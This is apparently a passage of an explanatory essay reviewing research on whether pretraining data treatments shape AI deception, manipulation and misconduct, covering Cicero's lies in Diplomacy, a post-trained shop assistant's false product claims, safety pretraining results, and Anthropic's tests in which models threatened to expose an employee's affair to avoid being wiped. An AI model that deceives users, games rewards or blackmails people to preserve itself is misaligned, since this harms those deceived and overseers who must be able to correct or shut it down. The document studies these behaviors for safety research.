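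Bakhtin and colleagues tried to keep Cicero honest. They wanted to label each training message with the moves it proposed, but a lying player's actual moves would have given the wrong label. So they estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest estimates when training the model that produced the labels. They kept the lies in the training data for the model that wrote Cicero's messages, but labeled each message with what it appeared to promise. During play, a separate planning program chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to match. One filter then looked for messages that contradicted the plan, and caught 65% of them in a test.

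Another filter blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's chances, such as one telling a player about an attack on them. The designers had built in the car seller's reason for silence. Even if all its messages were true, Cicero could leave its victim with a false belief. The planner also reconsidered its moves after every message, so Cicero could make a promise that matched its plan and break it a few minutes later.

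Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and found behavior worse than changes of plan. In one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, promised England that it would help defend the North Sea, and then told Germany that England believed the promise. In another, a player asked Cicero where it had been during a ten-minute outage, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

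Meta holds that honesty was part of Cicero's strength. It calls Cicero "largely honest and helpful" in the paper and presents honesty as a tactic on its project page. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert who worked on Cicero, says in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, and that the language model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data".

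A later measurement supports a weaker version of Meta's claim. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 games between people and Cicero, in which software looked for promises that the sender then broke. The software flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the flagged promises had really been broken and the software couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance. People suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, about twice the rate for human players. Cicero probably broke its word less often than people did, but it wasn't honest in the way Meta had described.

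Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) found in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* that agents playing the board game Diplomacy could gain by breaking agreements, but gained much less when their peers punished them for it.

Cicero doesn't show that deception can arise without examples, because it was trained on many. But even a perfect filter might not have prevented its oddest lie, that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Human players who write this are usually telling the truth, so the filter would keep their messages, even though the claim is false when a program repeats it.

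| System | What it learned from | Human examples to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pluribus (poker) | Games against itself | None |
| DeepNash (Stratego) | Games against itself | None |
| Agents that played dead | Selection for survival | None |
| Negotiation agents | Human dialogues, then rewards | Few, if any |
| Cicero (Diplomacy) | Internet text, human messages and self-play | Many |

### Rewarding a shop assistant

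*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the gearbox example with language models. The model played an assistant in an online shop and could see each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. Sometimes the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer had asked for. The researchers compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that here rewarded it for satisfying customers.

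| What the assistant's table showed | Said the product had the feature, before | Said so, after |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model believed, and found that its claims no longer reliably matched its beliefs, so it had not simply lost track of the facts. It said yes to most customers, whatever the table showed. This is closer to indifference to the truth than to a carefully planned lie, but it could still lead a customer to buy the wrong phone.

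The reward made false claims more common. But the model had read a lot of dishonest sales talk in pretraining, and it made some false claims before the rewards began. Other tests have the same problem. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), models played a car seller who privately knew about defects, and they sometimes hid the defects or played them down without being told to deceive. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models competed for contracts and revised their strategies after seeing the results. The models became more deceptive, but even before revising anything, each had made a false claim in at least 84% of its single-round bids.

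A model that deceives in such a test may only be continuing the story it was given in a familiar way, in which case the test doesn't show that it formed a deceptive aim of its own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this objection to a well-known experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. If the objection is right, a clean corpus might have changed the result, because the model would never have read about a trader who lied to his boss.

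### What examples could still add

Defenders of filtering can accept the DeepNash evidence and still argue that examples matter, because reward strengthens only what a model already tries. The negotiation agents chose each reply from ten drafts written by a model trained to imitate people. Lewis and colleagues note that this model would give a deceptive line a low probability, because the people it imitated were mostly honest. A line too unlikely to appear among the ten drafts could never be chosen.

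The agents practiced in 4,086 simulated conversations. By a rough calculation, a model that tries a certain lie in one conversation out of 100 will almost certainly try it during that much practice, and the reward can then reinforce it. If a cleaner corpus cut the rate to one in a million, the model would have about a 0.4% chance of trying the lie even once.

For simple lies, however, the rate is unlikely to fall that far. A model makes mistakes, and "The gearbox is fine" is a very common sentence, so sooner or later the model will say it about a bad gearbox and make a sale. An elaborate scheme is much less likely to arise by chance. Suppose a plot like Iago's needs five steps, each of which a model would take by chance one time in 20, and none of which is rewarded on its own. The whole plot would turn up once in 3.2 million attempts. A model trained on *Othello* could try it on purpose.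 A model that plans well might also work it out from what it knows about jealousy, and this becomes more plausible as models improve.

Examples may also make lies more effective. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples graded for deception made a model's lies more successful in control conversations, without clearly changing how often it lied when it had an incentive. The study also found that some models lied readily when instructed to, but much less when they had only an incentive. Examples may add mostly to a model's knowledge of how to deceive, while rewards supply much of its propensity to do so.

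Removing deceptive text could plausibly make a model's deception rarer, clumsier or slower to appear, especially where developers do little to reward it. It might also give the model fewer dishonest characters to draw on in emergent misalignment. But if the rewards favor a simple lie, the benefit could disappear after enough training. To measure the benefit, researchers could train one model on a clean corpus and another on an ordinary one, reward both for selling faulty cars, and count how many sales each makes before it starts to lie. None of the studies above made this comparison.

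### Manipulation and cruelty

Some manipulation can arise in the same way as deception. Honest text contains many facts about what influences people, such as that deadlines make them hurry and guilt makes them more generous. A model rewarded for sales could learn to mention a deadline whether or not there is one.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience picked its favorite from each pair of versions, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. For one model, Qwen, the share of campaign messages with populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to about 30%, and the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%. But for the other model, Llama, the share of social media posts with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under one training method.

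One campaign message from a trained model attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution". Training favored this kind of language because the audience approved of it, but the model must have learned the phrase, or phrases like it, from text about American politics. Manipulation may depend on examples more than plain lying does, because it often uses wording that already provokes strong feelings in a particular audience. Tactics that take months, such as gaslighting, may also be hard to discover by trial and error, since a single conversation gives little sign that they are working.

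Whether cruelty can arise without examples depends on what the pain is for. A model rewarded for each debt payment it collects could learn that frightened people pay sooner, even if its training text contained no bullying. The Athenians threatened Melos for a similar reason, to get tribute. In El and Zou's social media test, posts that encouraged harmful behavior became slightly more common, rising for Llama from about 10 in every 1,000 to as many as 14. But encouraging a reader to do something dangerous isn't the same as wanting to hurt him, and the numbers are small.

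Cruelty for its own sake is harder to learn from harmless text. Knowing that a remark will humiliate someone helps a kind person avoid making it. To make the remark with nothing to gain, a model would need some reason to treat the other person's pain as the goal. Ordinary rewards for sales, votes or winning games don't provide that reason, but a forum where people torment each other for fun contains examples of such cruelty. Filtering therefore has a better chance of preventing this kind of cruelty than of preventing the car seller's lie, provided the filter can find the examples.

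## Keeping the text and changing how the model meets it

Instead of deleting deceptive, manipulative or cruel text, a developer worried about what a model learns from it can attach a warning, have another model rewrite it, or leave it unchanged and add better examples. Researchers have tried all three, and several of their experiments include deletion for comparison.

### One forum post, treated five ways

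Suppose the traders' forum post about the flooded car is a little longer than before: "Shampoo the carpets. If they ask, it's never been in a flood. Old folks never lift the mats."

| Treatment | What the model would read |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Labelling | The whole post, with a marker meaning "bad" before the second and third sentences |
| Rewriting | "Some dishonest dealers shampoo the carpets of a flooded car and deny the flood. Buyers should lift the mats, because water can ruin the wiring." |
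| Refusal | A conversation in which a dealer asks how to hide flood damage, and an assistant declines and suggests admitting the damage and lowering the price |
| Addition | The original post and, elsewhere in the corpus, a new story about an AI that works for a dealer, finds the flood report and tells the buyer |

The rewritten version keeps the useful facts but removes the voice of somebody who would cheat an old person. That is an improvement if the worry is that the model will imitate him. But a model that has to recognize such posts would have less to learn from, because the rewritten version reads like a consumer guide and real swindlers don't write that way.

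### Marking the bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, developed the form of labelled pretraining that later studies build on:

1. A small classifier scores every sentence in the corpus, for example for toxicity.
2. A program puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence, depending on its score.
3. The model trains on all of it, including the markers.
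4. When somebody uses the model, the program starts the text with the "good" marker.

An ordinary model learns a blend of good and bad text:

P(next sentence) = P(good) × P(next sentence | good) + P(bad) × P(next sentence | bad)

Marking sentences in the training text as good or bad lets a model learn the two kinds separately, so a developer can ask it for only the good kind. The model still learns words and facts from the bad sentences.

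Korbak and colleagues tried this on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. When the models wrote without a prompt, their average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after labelled training. The researchers ran similar tests on private information, such as email addresses, and on untidy computer code.

They also tried filtering, dropping the documents with the worst average scores and repeating the others to keep the amount of training the same. Filtering came first or second at preventing unwanted output in all three tests, and it beat labelling on untidy code. But in the tests on private information and code, it damaged the model's general ability more than any other method did. Labelling usually left the model about as capable as ordinary training did.

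The comparison may slightly understate how well filtering can work. The researchers labelled single sentences but dropped whole documents, and Rathi and Radford's work on medical text suggests that filtering works better on smaller units. Repeated training on the same documents may also have caused some of the loss in ability.

Adding the labels earlier in training helped. In the test on private information, where lower scores are better, the model with labels throughout training scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for one that had them only in the second half and 0.0023 for one that had them only in the last tenth.

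Labelling leaves the bad behavior in the model, where somebody may find it. When Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would draw out offensive text, it kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds, whichever training method they had used. A label can even make the behavior easier to find. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied risky advice to a special token, and misalignment rose sharply when that token was in the model's instructions. In a variant described in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the developer deletes the token from the model before release. This removes the most direct way to trigger the behavior, but another prompt might still work.

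Labelling also needs a good classifier, although labelling mistakes do less harm than filtering mistakes. If the classifier wrongly labels the consumer guide to flooded cars as bad, the model still learns where silt collects. But steering the assistant away from text labelled bad could then make it reluctant to tell the retired nurse where to look.

### Rewriting the web

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined several treatments in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers first scored each passage from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the researchers kept the higher score to miss as little unsafe text as possible.

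Their scoring guide is strict about depictions. A brief mention of a crime scores a 3 and a detailed reference to illegal activity scores a 4, so the news story about the dishonest car dealer would probably score at least 3. The scale doesn't cover ordinary lying. Some of the models they tested as scorers made odd mistakes. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because it supposedly suggested self-harm, and another labeled Christmas worksheets for kindergartners as involving illegal activity.

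What happened next depended on the score:

- Text that scored 0 stayed as it was.
- For text that scored 1 to 3, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote an educational version, such as a teacher's script, a podcast or a conversation between a parent and child.
- Text that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why. The researchers then had a model turn these conversations into short articles with a moral lesson.

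The rewritten text alone came to more than 100 billion tokens. In one example, the original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It gives the place and the year, describes the three victims' bodies, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history connected to racism. The excerpt that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the place, the year and the souvenirs. It also wrongly describes the victims as hanging from trees, when the mob in Duluth used a lamppost.

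Fiction would suffer more. The rewriting instructions require every sentence to be safe when read alone, with an explanation next to anything sensitive. "'Never been in a flood,' said Marsh" breaks that rule, and so does almost everything Iago says to Othello. In a novel rewritten this way, explanations of why the villains are wrong would repeatedly interrupt their dialogue.

The last treatment labels unsafe text. The researchers scattered a special warning token through it, filling about 5% of the positions. While the finished model writes, a program called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations going at once. At each step it drops the half that are most likely, by the model's estimate, to lead to the warning token, then picks the most probable of the rest. This makes the model slower to run, because it has to generate text that is then discarded.

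All the models then had the same post-training, which included safety examples. Finally, the researchers trained them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
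| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After the mathematics problems | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Post-training made even the ordinary model refuse nearly every harmful request, so the different pretraining mattered mostly after further training. When the models were trained further on mathematics problems, the new data lowered the rate of compliance with harmful requests by about 16 percentage points, and SafeBeam lowered it by another 15. The label had to be present from early in training. When the researchers introduced it only in post-training, the rate after the mathematics problems was about 30%.

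Scoring the text takes a lot of compute relative to training a small model. By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Running one of the scorers, which had seven billion parameters, over the project's 600 billion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, more than the 6.1 × 10²¹ needed to train the model. For a model 100 times larger trained on the same text, the scoring would add only about 1.4% to the training compute.

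### Training on only the safest text

Maini and colleagues also tested the treatments in stages, starting with deletion alone. The figures are again the share of harmful requests the model complied with after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests followed |
|---|---|
| Everything, untreated | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
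| Moral lessons added | 23.0% |

Deleting everything that looked at all unsafe made the model slightly worse than training it on the unfiltered corpus. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. "Safety is not about censorship," they write, and they compare their approach to raising children, in which adults teach them about violence and injustice and explain why both are wrong.

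Maini and colleagues credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but their own figures show that the refusals helped more. The refusals helped by 8.5 points and the lessons by 2.1 or 5.1, because the paper gives the final result as 23.0% in a chart and 20.0% in the text.

A follow-up by members of the same group gives some support to the result for deletion. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained one model on safe text throughout and gave others the rewritten text and refusals from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the base models. With ordinary text generation, the models that got the new material after 20% or 60% did best, while SafeBeam worked best when the labels were present from the start. But none of these models was trained on an untreated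 corpus, so the follow-up doesn't show that deletion is worse than doing nothing.

Both studies mainly measure whether a model helps a user who asks for something harmful. A model trained on little text about fraud may not recognize that a request would help a fraudster, so it could fail this test without being more likely to deceive people itself.

The evidence on lost knowledge is mixed too. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text risks losing facts. But on a trivia test, their untreated model scored 35.2%, the model trained only on safe text scored 34.6%, and the model also trained on rewritten text scored 33.0%. In the follow-up by Sam and colleagues, the model that got the new material from the start scored 12.7% on trivia, and the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%.

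### Why Claude turned to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models played an assistant in a fictional organization. In one scenario, the assistant reads emails revealing that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three reasons Anthropic's Claude 4 models might have done this. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behavior. The behavior might have spread from training on other tasks. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that Claude relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would act. They favor the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, whereas in these tests the model acted on its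 own with tools such as email.

They suspect that Claude read the test as the opening of a dramatic story, and that it had learned how AIs behave in such stories mostly from science fiction. This fits the persona selection model and the results of a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The effect of the safety training seems to depend partly on the name. But the model still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, so losing its usual character can't be the whole explanation.

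The effect of later training is also evidence against the first two explanations. When the researchers gave a smaller model more reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, its behavior improved. If that kind of training had been causing the blackmail, more of it should have made the behavior worse.

None of this shows that the expectations came from science fiction, since Claude could have learned about blackmail from stories about people. In *Les Liaisons dangereuses*, Merteuil keeps her maid loyal with a secret that could get the maid locked up. In one blackmail response that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model reasons that it must survive to serve American interests, which sounds as much like a spy thriller as like HAL 9000.

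The researchers did not run the most direct test, which would be to remove only the evil-AI stories from pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closer, but its filter also removed friendly writing about AI. In its experiments, adding text about badly behaved AIs sometimes led to a better assistant and sometimes to a worse one.

### Stories and advice

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change these expectations by adding text. They began with 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave according to Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and act. The stories were not about blackmail or the other tests. Training a base model on them before a small amount of ordinary chat training significantly reduced its harmful choices.

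A larger collection worked better, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. It combined stories with invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Many of the stories show an AI dealing calmly with a difficult conversation and describe its thoughts. The researchers don't know whether that detail matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning in the smaller model.

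They also tried the more obvious approach of training Claude on scenarios much like the tests. Here they measured the average rate of harmful choices across three tests, so the figures are not comparable with the blackmail rates above. Training on about 30 million tokens of examples in which the assistant simply behaved well lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%.

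Just 3 million tokens of a different kind of text, conversations in which a user asks the assistant for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, did equally well. In one, the head of cybersecurity for a power grid asks whether automatic defenses should be able to shut off more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. The assistant takes the problem seriously, asks what went wrong when an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers, and declines to choose a new limit on its own. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

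Advice like this has to describe the wrong it rejects. To explain why somebody shouldn't bypass human oversight, an adviser has to say how it could happen and why it is tempting. After the advice training, Claude's response to the blackmail test spelled out the threat it could make to Kyle, then rejected it as manipulative and a violation of his privacy. But when Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate documents about the constitution, they told it never to quote a real AI model behaving badly, in case Claude learned that it behaves this way.

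The tests are constructed scenarios, so good results don't show how a model will behave in every real job. Training on text that resembles a test can also make the results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The advice conversations look less like the tests, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated check of behavior.

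### How long the added lessons last

Other studies also found that added documents can influence what a model learns later. *Model Spec Midtraining* reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on how earlier documents explained the fine-tuned behavior. Anthropic reports that adding such documents worked better than fine-tuning alone, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

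The influence can be easy to undo. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a large model on 190 million tokens about a charter that shares work out fairly and ignores price. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the fairest choice was also the cheapest. When the fairest and cheapest choices later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

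The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples changed so that the assistant chose the cheaper crew over the fairer one. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the problem.

The model also followed rules less reliably when it had only read about them. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning. The large model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the documents described these clauses without showing an AI applying them.

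This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach a model honesty by adding essays about it. It is also slight further evidence that training a model on text about fraud may not lead it to commit fraud. The parallel is loose, because a typical corpus contains far more text about fraud than this one contained of the charter, and much of that text includes worked examples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether depictions of dangerous AIs make models misbehave. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the effects of added documents tended to disappear when the models learned to reason through problems, and more realistic tests showed no clear benefit. Kutasov and colleagues found a benefit that survived reinforcement learning, but they used different documents, models and later training. Baines and colleagues also point out that the leading companies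 may have better methods than the published ones.

Added text seems especially weak when training rewards bad behavior. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being a good AI. The aim was to keep a model that learned to cheat on tasks from misbehaving more broadly. The model defended this belief even in a debate, but the documents did not prevent the broader misbehavior, while putting a similar message directly in the instructions during training did prevent it. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their stories and advice would stop a model from learning to cheat when the rewards encourage it.

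### The four approaches compared

| Approach | Cost | What the model still knows | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Scoring the corpus, plus the lost text | Little about a subject that the filter removes thoroughly | Strong for specialized knowledge, mixed for conduct |
| Labelling | Scoring the corpus, and sometimes slower output | Nearly everything, including how to do harm | Good for rude text and harmful requests in small models, little on deception |
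| Rewriting | Scoring the corpus and generating a great deal of text | Many facts, with less detail and fewer real voices | Encouraging, but mostly from one research group and small models |
| Addition | Relatively little text, but it needs careful writing | Everything in the original corpus | Large effects in constructed tests, conflicting results on how long they last |

Deletion is the natural choice when the knowledge itself is dangerous, as with the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed, because each of the other approaches can leave that knowledge in the model. With *Othello* or a fraud judgment, the developer usually wants the model to know what happened but not imitate it. Addition and labelling both allow that without changing the text. Rewriting is harder to justify for such works because the details it removes are often the reason for keeping them.
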